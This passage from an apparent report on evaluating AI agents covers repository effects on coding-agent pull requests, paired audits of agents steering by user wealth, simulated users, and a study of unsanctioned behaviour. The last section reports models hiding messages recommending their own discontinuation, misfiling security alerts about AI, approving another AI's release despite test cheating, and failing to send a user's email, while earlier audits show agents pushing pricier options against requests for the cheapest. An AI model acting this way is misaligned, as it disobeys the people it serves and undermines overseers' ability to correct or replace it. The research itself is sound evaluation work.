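Here u_j is how far a repository's typical wait lies from the average, and e_ij is how far one pull request's wait lies from that typical wait. The ICC is u_j's share of their combined variance. The logarithm puts waits of minutes and weeks on one scale, so a repository whose pull requests wait 2, 4 and 8 days counts as about as variable as one whose pull requests wait 2, 4 and 8 hours.

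The ICC was 0.50 with no measured characteristics in the model. It fell to 0.39 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.52, across 392 repositories) when Russo added the size and type of the change, the agent, and the repository's popularity, language, activity, size and age. About two fifths of the remaining variation in waiting time therefore lies between repositories. The size and age of the codebase explained almost nothing. Removing one unusual repository lowers the ICC to 0.31.

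Repositories also differ in how quickly they deal with human contributors. To test whether they differ more for agents, Russo took 280 repositories with at least ten agent and ten human pull requests each (10,623 by agents and 36,102 by humans in total) and fitted the model separately to the agent and human pull requests. The between-repository variance was 1.09 for agents and 0.62 for humans, a ratio of 1.76 (95% interval 1.41 to 2.18). In a repository one standard deviation slower than average, an agent's pull request typically waits about 2.8 times as long as in an average repository, and a human's about 2.2 times as long. The ICCs were 0.30 for agents and 0.17 for humans. The agent ICC is lower than the 0.39 above because the pull requests and the measured characteristics are different.

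The ratio depends on how the data are handled. AIDev's records stop at the end of July 2025, but Russo collected the human outcomes in June 2026, so slow human pull requests had eleven more months to close and enter the sample. Counting human pull requests still open at the end of July 2025 as unresolved raised the ratio from 1.39 to 1.76. Other reasonable choices gave ratios between about 1.5 and 2. The conclusion that repositories differ more for agents is fairly safe, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

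A long wait can be due to a project's review process rather than poor work by the agent. The same patch might be merged within a minute if a developer runs the agent in their own project and accepts whatever it produces, or after a week if two maintainers must approve every change. In AIDev, 58% of the agent pull requests that were eventually merged went in within six minutes of opening. Among those that drew a review or comment, the median was 2.2 hours. The ICC therefore reflects differences in how projects handle agents' work as well as differences in the work itself. Rejections also vary more between repositories for agents than for humans, but they too depend on the maintainers' standards as well as on the code.

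As a placebo check, Russo repeated the analysis on pull request size, which is set before review starts. If the gap between agents and humans arose only during review, their ICCs for size should have been similar. The agents' ICC was higher by 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15), nearly as large as the 0.13 gap for waiting time. So part of the difference probably exists before review, perhaps because people give agents small chores in some repositories and large features in others.

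### How pooled comparisons mislead

If repositories treat pull requests differently, an agent's overall acceptance rate depends on where people use it. Suppose two equally capable agents each open 100 pull requests across two repositories, one with lenient maintainers and one with strict ones. The agent that opened more of its pull requests in the lenient repository would probably have the higher acceptance rate.

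| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient repository | 72 of 80 accepted (90%) | 19 of 20 accepted (95%) |
| Strict repository | 6 of 20 accepted (30%) | 32 of 80 accepted (40%) |
| Both together | 78 of 100 accepted (78%) | 51 of 100 accepted (51%) |

Agent D does better in both repositories, but Agent C leads by 27 points overall because most of its pull requests went to the lenient one. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If each agent had sent half of its pull requests to each repository, C would have scored 60% and D 67.5%. The same reversal can happen when agents receive different mixes of easy and hard tasks.

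In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a partial reversal of this sort. They compared the five agents on 7,156 AIDev pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. Overall, maintainers accepted 77.9% of Codex's pull requests and 61.6% of Devin's, but for work on tests they accepted 59.6% of Codex's and 64.7% of Devin's.

Codex was ahead on new features and far ahead on bug fixes, where maintainers accepted 83.0% of its pull requests and 45.6% of Devin's, so this isn't a full Simpson's paradox. The reversal on tests could also be due to chance. Pinna and colleagues made 64 comparisons, each between two agents on one kind of task. Six met their strict threshold for statistical significance, and none of those involved tests.

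Pinna and colleagues also conclude that the kind of task is a dominant factor in whether pull requests are accepted, because acceptance rates range from 84.0% for routine chores to 55.4% for performance improvements, a gap of 29 percentage points. But the gap between Codex and Devin on bug fixes is 37 points, so the choice of agent seems to matter more there. Comparing agents within each kind of task still doesn't separate the results by repository. The significance tests treat every pull request as independent, even when many come from one repository, and Pinna and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the results look more certain than they are.

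Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, compared the two approaches. They followed 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025, and recorded when someone first changed or deleted each line. They measured the difference with a hazard ratio, which is the chance that a surviving agent line is modified at a given moment, divided by the same chance for a human line. A ratio above 1 means agent code gets modified sooner.

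An across-repository estimate compares agent lines with human lines from any project. If people mostly use an agent in projects that rewrite their code often, its code will look short-lived even if it is as good as anyone's. A within-repository estimate compares lines only with others from the same project. Counting only changes to the structure of the code, and not new names or formatting, Rahman and colleagues obtained these hazard ratios:

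| | Across repositories | Within repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | about 0.84 | about 1.17 |
| The other four agents | about 0.91 | about 0.72 |

For Devin, one estimate is above 1 and the other is below, but neither is clearly different from 1. For the other agents, whose lines came mostly from Copilot, the within-repository estimate is the only one of the four that is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.48 to 0.92). Their code seems to last longer than human code in the same projects, perhaps because it is better or because agents get tasks in parts of the code that rarely change.

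A few projects can dominate an across-repository estimate. Some repositories contain generated files or copies of other people's code, and one update can replace every line in them. About 96% of these lines came from human pull requests, mostly in a single file. With these lines included, the across-repository hazard ratio for the four agents was 0.38, which makes agent code look far more durable than human code. Excluding them raised the ratio to 0.89 but changed the within-repository estimate much less.

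Devin's results depend heavily on one pull request to pdfme, a library for making PDFs. It added 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the study, and only 4.8% of those lines later changed. For all kinds of change combined, Devin's across-repository hazard ratio was 0.90 with that pull request and 1.42 without it.

Lines in one repository also tend to change together, because one edit can alter hundreds of them. Rahman and colleagues compared Devin's code with human code across repositories in 22 analyses. When they treated each line as independent, they found in 15 of them that Devin's code was modified sooner. That fell to 3, about what chance would produce, once they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. They also ran 22 analyses within repositories and found no difference in any of them, but only 31 repositories contained both kinds of code, so they could easily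 have missed a real difference.

### The effect of adopting an agent

An agent can also change a project's output more in some repositories than in others. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) estimated the agent's effect on output separately for repositories where the agent was the first visible AI tool and for those that had already used an AI assistant in their code editor. These estimates are conditional average treatment effects, where the condition is earlier AI use.

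Agarwal and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in repositories that adopt an agent with the change in similar repositories that haven't adopted one. If monthly commits (saved changes to the code) rise by 40% among adopters and by 10% in the comparison group, the estimated effect is 1.4/1.1, an increase of about 27%. They matched each adopter with up to three repositories that used the same main language and had similar activity before the adoption.

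| Estimated effect of adopting an agent | Agent was the first AI tool (401 repositories) | Earlier AI assistant (117 repositories) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +18% | +19% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

The speed gains appeared mainly in codebases where the agent was the first AI tool. The gap between these codebases and those that already used AI tools is 2.7 times its standard error for commits and 3.0 times for lines added, so it is unlikely to be chance. Quality warnings and complexity rose by similar amounts in both groups. The second group is small, though, and the standard error of its 19% rise in warnings is large enough that the true effect could be zero.

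It is less clear that earlier AI use explains the difference in speed. The repositories with an earlier assistant had more than five times as many stars on average and about three times as many pull requests. Large, busy projects may gain less from agents, whatever tools they have used before, because their maintainers can't review code any faster. The quality results also have a problem, because complexity in the second group was already rising relative to the comparison repositories two months before the first agent pull request, and the agent can't have caused that early rise.

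### Repositories, launchers and versions

Even within-repository comparisons don't separate several possible explanations, the first of which is the choice of agent. Of the 392 repositories behind the overall ICC of 0.39, 285 received pull requests from only one of the five agents. If such a repository is slow, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the repository or how that agent works there. Russo found an ICC of 0.21 in the 107 repositories with several agents and 0.47 in the rest, so the overall figure may not apply to a team that uses several agents.

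Results also depend on who launches the agent. Project owners or members launched at least 44% of the agent pull requests in Russo's comparison but wrote only 28% of the human ones. Someone who can approve their own agent's work has little reason to wait. However, adding the launcher's role to the model explained only about 10% of the between-repository variance in rejections and almost none of the variance in waiting time. The launcher was unknown for a fifth of the agent pull requests, mostly Devin's. Role also doesn't measure how well a person writes instructions or how carefully they check the result.

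Agents also change over time while keeping the same name. Devin's acceptance rate rose from about 60% to 80% over the 32 weeks of Pinna and colleagues' data, while Codex appears only in the last 12. When Pinna and colleagues limited the comparison to the last 11 weeks, Codex's lead over Devin in acceptance rate shrank from 16 points to 12. They can't tell whether Devin improved because of a new model, more experienced users or different tasks. All the AIDev comparisons between agents date from 2025, so they are weak evidence of which agent is best now.

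Finally, public data leave out many traits of a repository that could affect results, such as the quality of its tests, its unwritten review rules and how well its documentation explains the code. Russo looked for written policies on agents' contributions and found them in force in only 7 of 316 repositories, too few to estimate their effect. Randomisation can address some of these problems, as in the experiments that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran with software developers. Researchers can also keep the agent and task the same and change only the code.

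### Rewriting the code without changing what it does

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, took 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and rewrote the surrounding code so it looked different but behaved the same. Their program typically targeted about 7% of the lines, and might swap the two branches of an "if" statement, rename a variable or insert lines that never run. The researchers tested each of four models in two scaffolds on both benchmarks, giving 16 configurations. In each, the agent attempted every task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions.

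The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations. In six of them, the fall was larger than run-to-run noise could plausibly explain, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one such result. Most of the effects were small, and the largest was a fall of 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple scaffold called mini-SWE agent on SWE-Bench Pro. Superficial coding style is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 40-point gaps between codebases on that benchmark, although real codebases can differ in far more than 7% of their lines.

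Three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two thirds of the 6.7-point fall. Success on one of them dropped by 50 points, while the other 23 tasks lost about 2.5 points on average. The 6.7-point average therefore describes almost none of the tasks. It could also be quite different with another 26 tasks, and the margins of error that Mahmud and colleagues report do not account for this because they cover only repeated runs on the same tasks.

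Most of the individual task results are weak evidence on their own. With 20 runs on each side, only a change of about 25 points or more stands out from noise. Of the 432 combinations of task and configuration, 14 showed a change that large, and chance could produce up to about 22 at the usual 5% level. Some of the smaller falls are probably due to luck, though a 50-point fall is harder to explain that way. One Seaborn task improved by 55 points in one configuration.

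The harm also depended on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, the model Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent but 5.5 in the more complex OpenCode. MiniMax M2.5 showed the opposite pattern, losing 2.7 points in mini-SWE agent and 0.5 in OpenCode. A company therefore can't rely on results from someone else's scaffold to pick a robust model.

Mahmud and colleagues read 20 of the runs to see what had gone wrong. In one, the agent searched the code for a word from the bug report and found many useless lines that the rewriting program had added. In another, it wrongly blamed a failing test on the rewritten code and submitted a faulty patch. Success rates also don't reflect the extra cost of working on rewritten code. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost between 4% and 23% more on the rewritten code, depending on the configuration.

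Rewriting code can lower agents' success rates much more in other kinds of work. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports tests on security analysis, using rewrites meant to resemble ordinary improvements to the code's structure, robustness or performance. On average, success rates fell by 32% to 38% of their original value, depending on the type of rewrite. Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold, for example, succeeded 26% of the time on the original code and between 7% and 30% of the time after different rewrites. Small losses in bug fixing are therefore weak evidence that an agent's losses will be small in security work.

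## How agent behaviour differs between users

Two people can get different results from the same agent because it treats them differently, or because they ask for different things and check its work in different ways. Records of ordinary use don't separate these causes. If an agent often fails a particular developer, the cause could be the model, a difficult codebase or the developer's habit of giving one-line instructions. An evaluator can test whether the agent treats users differently by sending it the same request on behalf of different users.

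### The paired audit

In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested employers for discrimination by sending them similar CVs under different names. A paired audit applies this idea to an agent. The evaluator writes a request that reveals nothing about the user, such as "find me a flight to Chicago", and invents two users who differ in only one fact, such as wealth. The agent handles the request several times for each user, from the same starting state. The difference between the two average outcomes estimates the effect of that fact, and the evaluator compares it with the variation between runs for the same user.

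Suppose an agent recommends flights averaging $300 to the wealthy user and $260 to the poor one over ten runs each, and prices for the same user have a standard deviation of $50 between runs. The standard error of the gap is 50 × √(2/10), or about $22. The $40 gap is only 1.8 standard errors, so it could well be due to chance. With 40 runs each, the standard error falls to $11 and the same gap would be convincing.

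A gap in agent behaviour between one richer and one poorer user, however convincing, is evidence only about those two users. Wealth might matter when the user is a lawyer and make no difference when the user is a nurse, so the evaluator needs many pairs, just as a benchmark needs many tasks. If wealth has no effect, each pair's gap is equally likely to favour either side, and the chance that all 16 of 16 pairs favour the same side is 2/2^16, or about 1 in 33,000. A sign-flip test also accounts for the size of the gaps. It tries all 65,536 combinations of signs for the 16 gaps and counts how often the average gap is at least as large as the observed one.

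Some audits ignore the direction of each gap between users and report only the average size. That average is above zero even when the fact about the user has no effect, because two runs for the same user also differ. These audits need a control in which the agent gets the identical prompt twice.

### Steering by inferred wealth

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran about 325,000 experiments on 13 agents. Each agent had to recommend five flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes from a fixed list of 200. The 32 invented users, all named Alex, covered every combination of five facts with two values each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. They therefore formed 16 pairs of one wealthy and one poor user who matched on the other four facts. There were four kinds of request (no stated preference, cheapest, best quality and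 a firm limit, usually on price), each with five neutral opening remarks. In the main condition, the agent had a tool for looking up the user's profile, but the request didn't include an instruction to use it.

Eight of the 13 agents recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every kind of purchase for which they produced enough valid answers. The table shows how much more expensive the options recommended to wealthy users were for four of the 13 agents, both with the full profile available and with one fact hidden.

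| | Flights: full profile | Finances hidden | Employment hidden | Insurance per month: full profile | Finances hidden | Employment hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $224 | $284 | −$9 | $317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $197 | $217 | −$3 | $246 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $123 | $122 | −$14 | $171 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | −$2 | $25 | $56 | −$7 | $77 |

GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of runs but recommended nearly the same flights to everyone, so an agent can read this information without acting on it. With Qwen3.5-35B, the gap for doctoral programmes reached $3,827 a year.

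Recommending pricier flights to wealthy users isn't obviously harmful when they state no preference, since they may be glad of a better seat, but that reasoning doesn't apply when they ask for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, and agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides price. The gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were $21 and $20. Opus therefore mostly followed the instruction, and its overall gap, the largest of any model, came mainly from requests that left the price open. A price limit in dollars brought the gap close to zero in most of the capable models, though not in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

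Hiding the user's finances nearly eliminated the steering, but hiding their employment increased it for both flights and insurance in 12 of the 13 agents. Every agent served the same 32 users, so the 12 results aren't independent, but such a consistent rise is unlikely to be luck. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the agents rely more on the remaining financial information when employment is hidden. A user who hides their job title for privacy could end up paying more.

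The agents could also work out a user's wealth from email. Each user had an inbox of ten messages, two about each fact. No agent showed a significant gap when it saw only the subject lines, which were the same for rich and poor users. Opus's gap for flights was $59 when it could open all ten messages and $248 when it could open only two. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and with a limit of two it opened the two financial messages in 97% of runs. It probably gave them more weight because it had nothing else to read.

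Giving agents access to personal data raised the price of the flights they recommended by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor users, compared with agents that had no personal data. An average over an equal mix of the two groups would hide most of this difference, showing a rise of only $17. A score for returning five valid flights would be the same for both groups, and individual users can't notice the gap because they see only their own recommendations.

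Gaps between real users are probably smaller than these, because the invented users were extremes. One email listed capital gains of $847,000, and its counterpart was about a tax credit for people on low incomes. Most real users are somewhere in between, and they can also reply to a bad recommendation, which the invented users couldn't.

### When the same person gives a different answer

A paired audit treats facts about the user as fixed, but people don't describe themselves consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this inconsistency changes the financial advice that models give. A US survey had asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. The scale had four levels, and 41% of them chose a different answer the second time. The researchers gave seven models the profiles of 800 of these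 households and asked each model what share of a household's savings should be in stocks, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping all other facts the same. The models gave single replies and took no actions, but an agent that manages money would depend on the same answers.

| What changed | Average change in recommended stock share, by model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt twice, 200 households) | 0.6 to 4.2 points |
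| The same person's answer, 2007 or 2009 | 10.5 to 16.3 points |
| The same, counting only people whose answer changed | 24 to 35 points |

The remaining variation comes from real differences between people. A person's two answers changed the advice by about half of its standard deviation across all the households (0.43 to 0.52 times). An evaluator who only repeated the same prompts would find the advice very steady and miss this variation.

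Some of the change in answers was real, since a financial crisis came between the two surveys. But answers also changed by 11 to 18 points in a separate group of 171 people who answered twice in laboratory studies, without a crisis in between.

How far should the advice move? Bakshi and colleagues use the same logic as partial pooling. The best estimate of a person's attitude lies between their answer x and the value m that their age, wealth and other facts predict:

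estimate = m + λ(x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²)/(1 − R²).

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, estimated from the correlation between the two surveys (0.47), and R² is the share of variance in answers that the other facts predict (0.21). This makes λ about 0.33, so when an answer moves by one level, the estimate should move by about a third of a level. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as this rule allows. That multiple is much less certain than the changes in advice themselves. It depends, for example, on the assumption that a model doesn't discount the answers when a prompt describes them as very reliable. If the true reliability were 0.8, the multiple would fall to between 1.3 and 1.5 for six models and to nearly 1 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

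Advice also changed more for younger people, by an average of 20 points for those under 40 compared with 10 for those aged 60 and over. This was because younger people changed their answers more often, and those changes had a larger effect on the models' advice.

Warning the models that clients' answers were unreliable made most models' advice steadier, but it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused to take any risk. Asking the client about a changed answer worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 households, a one-level change in the answer moved the advice by 33.5 points, but only 1.9 points of that remained when the adviser asked about the change and the client said they had picked the wrong option. When the client confirmed the change, the advice moved slightly further than it would have without the question. Real clients will be less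 clear than the scripted ones, so this is a best case.

If a study compares users from only one session each, part of the difference between two users will come from what they happened to say that day.

### Stated traits and affiliations

An agent may also respond to who the user is or works for. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tested this on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that is now well out of date. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution or an organisation run by Uyghurs. None of the descriptions was relevant to the code. CrowdStrike repeated each combination five times, giving 30,250 prompts per model.

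R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when given no description, and in 27.2% when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Each description had 250 answers, so if the answers are independent, the gap is about 2.2 times its standard error. That would be fairly good evidence from a single planned comparison, but chance would produce one or two rises that large among 120 comparisons. The case for a real effect is stronger because CrowdStrike found significant increases for several subjects that are politically sensitive in China, including Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. Another model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human on 91% of the 85 answers checked.

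The effect doesn't seem to be general. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reports a test of demographic descriptions of the user. An automatic checker found 916 security issues, nearly all minor, in 16,117 answers from the model GPT-OSS-120B. The count was 48 for a neutral prompt and ranged from 34 to 71 across the descriptions. The difference between 71 and 48 is about twice its standard error, which is unremarkable for the most extreme of at least 13 descriptions. Some other measures of code quality did vary with the description. These results don't contradict CrowdStrike's, because CrowdStrike tested political affiliations rather than personal traits.

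*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) put four questions about giving up smoking to six models on behalf of 12 invented users, collecting 2,880 answers. The differences between users narrowed in all six models when an instruction listed the core facts that every user should get. But the instruction raised the overall number of facts in some models and lowered it in others, so equal treatment sometimes meant that people got less information on average. The users differed in age, expertise and smoking history at the same time, so the study can't show which of these caused a difference.

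### How people use agents

Users also differ in how they supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users of its coding agent, Claude Code, by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one message from the user and the work that follows.)

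Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve every action and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who dislike the agent rarely reach 750 sessions, so some of the difference may come from which users keep using it. Either way, an evaluator who counted interruptions as failures would wrongly conclude that the agent gets worse as its users gain experience. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone.

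Results also vary with users' skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Sessions by apparent novices had success confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or above. These figures compare sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, subject and month.

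The gap between novices and more skilled users may overstate the effect of skill, because Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. Experts may also be more likely to run the tests that count as evidence of success. Novices' sessions reached at least partial success, a looser measure, 77% of the time, compared with 91% to 92% for users of intermediate skill or above.

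For working style, the best public evidence comes from Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, who collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. They grouped the sessions by how much of the committed code the agent wrote:

| | Human wrote all of it | Both contributed | Agent wrote over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25% | 34% | 41% |
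| Share of the agent's code that users kept | – | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| New security warnings per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Developers who left all the writing to the agent kept more of its code, and that code triggered about three times as many security warnings as code from sessions where developer and agent shared the writing. These developers may have checked the code less or been building different kinds of software, but the data are insufficient to separate these explanations. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts regardless of their working style, while interruptions ranged from 3.5% to 5.2% of turns.

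These averages depend on whose sessions are in the data. Between April and September 2026, SWE-chat grew from 205 to 707 repositories, and the share of agent code that users kept rose from 44% to 59%. The rise could be due to better agents or to a different mix of developers. One company's repository still accounts for 16% of the sessions, and the dataset excludes sessions in which the user gave up and committed nothing. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions, but 5,785 of them come from SWE-chat, so the two datasets are not independent.

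*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) had real people attempt retail tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service test, in their own words. Each participant attempted four of 18 tasks with the same agent, GPT-4o. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI. Most combinations of dialect and age group had about 40 people. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the size of the gap may not apply to current agents. The comparison also doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the dialect or the groups approached the tasks differently.

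### Whether simulated users can replace real ones

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so many evaluators have a language model play the user. This makes tests easy to repeat, but the results don't reliably match those from tests with people. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the user, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference that evaluators could easily mistake for an improvement in the agent.

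*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these comparisons, in which 451 people and 31 simulators acted as users on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators gave higher success rates than people did. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation gave lower rates, probably because they were bad at following the task instructions.

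The simulators were easier for the agent to deal with than people were. When GPT-4o played the user, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulators also tended to give all their details at the start, so the agent had less need to ask. Zhou and colleagues instructed one simulator to behave more like a person, which improved some features of its behaviour but made the overall match worse. Their human participants were also playing a role, so the 63.6% may differ from the rate with customers who have their own money at stake.

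Simulators also represent some groups worse than others. Seshadri and colleagues compared success rates with simulated and real users at six levels of task difficulty. The average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulation also underestimated success on the hardest tasks. Regression to the mean probably explains part of this, because they defined the hardest tasks as those the agent failed in all five simulated runs.

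A simulated user can seem human and still give misleading results. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real coding sessions, four annotators tried to pick the real user from pairs of sessions. They chose the simulator in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that three sets of quality checks failed to detect a simulator that gave one agent more favourable feedback, even though the bias changed the agents' scores and ranking.

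*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) proposes a more demanding test. It finds actions that a real user objected to in a recorded session, then replays the session with one agent that repeats them and another that avoids them. If the simulator is faithful, the second agent should do better, after accounting for how much effort it requires from the user. This test would expose a simulator that gives the same replies whatever the agent does. It might not expose a bias towards one company's agent, because a biased simulator could still object to the same mistakes.

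## How unsafe behaviour depends on the situation

The audits of user wealth changed one fact about the user and kept the request the same. Researchers can also change one fact about the situation, such as whether anyone will check the agent's work. The largest experiment of this kind is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It measured how 12 features of a situation change the rate of unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that a model takes on its own and that violate norms or human intentions. The researchers avoid the word "misaligned" because it suggests that the model's values differ from people's, and much of the behaviour they saw could have more ordinary causes, such as confusion.

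### Twelve factors in eleven environments

The 11 environments are simulated office jobs, built from six basic scenarios. In one, the model is a spam filter and can misfile a security alert about an AI. In another, it picks out important messages for a chief executive and can hide one that recommends discontinuing the AI. In a third, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the model can fail to send it. GPT-5 judged each run against a written description of the behaviour in question.

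| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour |
| Whether its goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| Whether it faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant content (filler) |
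| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its reasoning is private | Label for its written reasoning |

The strategic factors come from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. If models misbehave for strategic reasons, they should do it more when they have something to gain and are unlikely to be caught.

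For each run, software set every factor at random and independently of the others. The researchers collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, and the judge found unsanctioned behaviour in 21% of the runs.

### The statistical model

Järviniemi and colleagues used a Bayesian logistic regression. For model M in environment E, the chance of unsanctioned behaviour is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b_ME − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))).

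F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the 12 factors in a run. Each c is a fitted function that assigns a number to each value of its factor, and a higher number means more unsanctioned behaviour. The intercept b_ME is the baseline level for one model in one environment.

The odds of unsanctioned behaviour are exp(b_ME + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)), so each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. If a goal conflict adds 0.69 to the sum, it doubles the odds, because exp(0.69) is about 2.

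The analysis uses separate intercepts because some models and environments produce far more unsanctioned behaviour than others, and some combinations have many more runs. Some environments also lack a factor. The spam filter environment, for example, never includes a goal conflict, so if it had no intercept of its own, its low or high rate of unsanctioned behaviour would distort the estimated effect of goal conflict.

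A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each unknown, and updates it with the data. The prior for each intercept is centred on −3, which corresponds to a rate of about 5%. The prior for each c is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, which pulls poorly measured effects towards zero. Six of the models had so little data that one analysis mostly returned the prior, so the researchers left them out of that result.

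When Järviniemi and colleagues pool several models and environments, they let the intercepts vary but keep each c the same everywhere, so the pooled estimates are average effects. A statistical model could also let each environment have its own effects, spread around an average, but they say they would need many more environments for that. More runs don't make up for having only six basic scenarios. The same limit applies when thousands of tasks come from only three codebases.

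### Which factors mattered

The four factors with the largest effects were a stated goal, a goal conflict, instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about acting independently. In separate analyses of each model in each environment, a stated goal or a goal conflict increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. Private reasoning and threats to the AI had less consistent effects, and the effects of human review were even less consistent.

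Whether an unsafe action would work made little difference to the models' behaviour, which is some evidence that they don't misbehave to bring about a result. But the signs of whether it would work were often subtle. In one environment, the only sign that withholding an email would achieve nothing was a calendar entry showing that the user would meet its recipient later that day. Descriptions of goal conflicts could fill several paragraphs, so the models may have noticed them more.

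To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each improves the regression's predictions over one with intercepts only. Let S be the improvement from the strategic factors alone, N the improvement from the others alone and T the improvement from all 12. The strategic share is

(S − N + T) / 2T.

If S were 60, N were 50 and T were 100, the share would be 55%. The actual share was slightly over half on average and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable. The average being close to half is hard to interpret, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, because a different list of factors would have given a different share.

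More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but much of that trend comes from the chip-purchase environment. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user to clarify first, as a cautious assistant might, but this counted as unsanctioned because the matter was urgent. When the researchers excluded this environment and three others in which the behaviour was arguably innocent, the effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller in the more capable half of the models, though their direction was as consistent as before.

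Filler increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, decreased it in Meta's, and had almost no effect on Google's and mixed effects on OpenAI's.

The environment itself also mattered a great deal, and differently for each model:

| Rate of unsanctioned behaviour | Failing to send the chip email | Failing to flag a wrong automated decision | Approving an AI's release despite signs that it cheated on tests |
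|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 17% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 9% | 100% |

Some of the rates in the last column are high because many models didn't read all the records they were supposed to review. Across all their runs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have a rate of 9%. But GPT-5's cases all come from one environment, which the researchers ran more often than the others. If each environment counted equally, GPT-5's rate would be 2.7% and Sonnet's would be 9.4%.

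### Circular analysis

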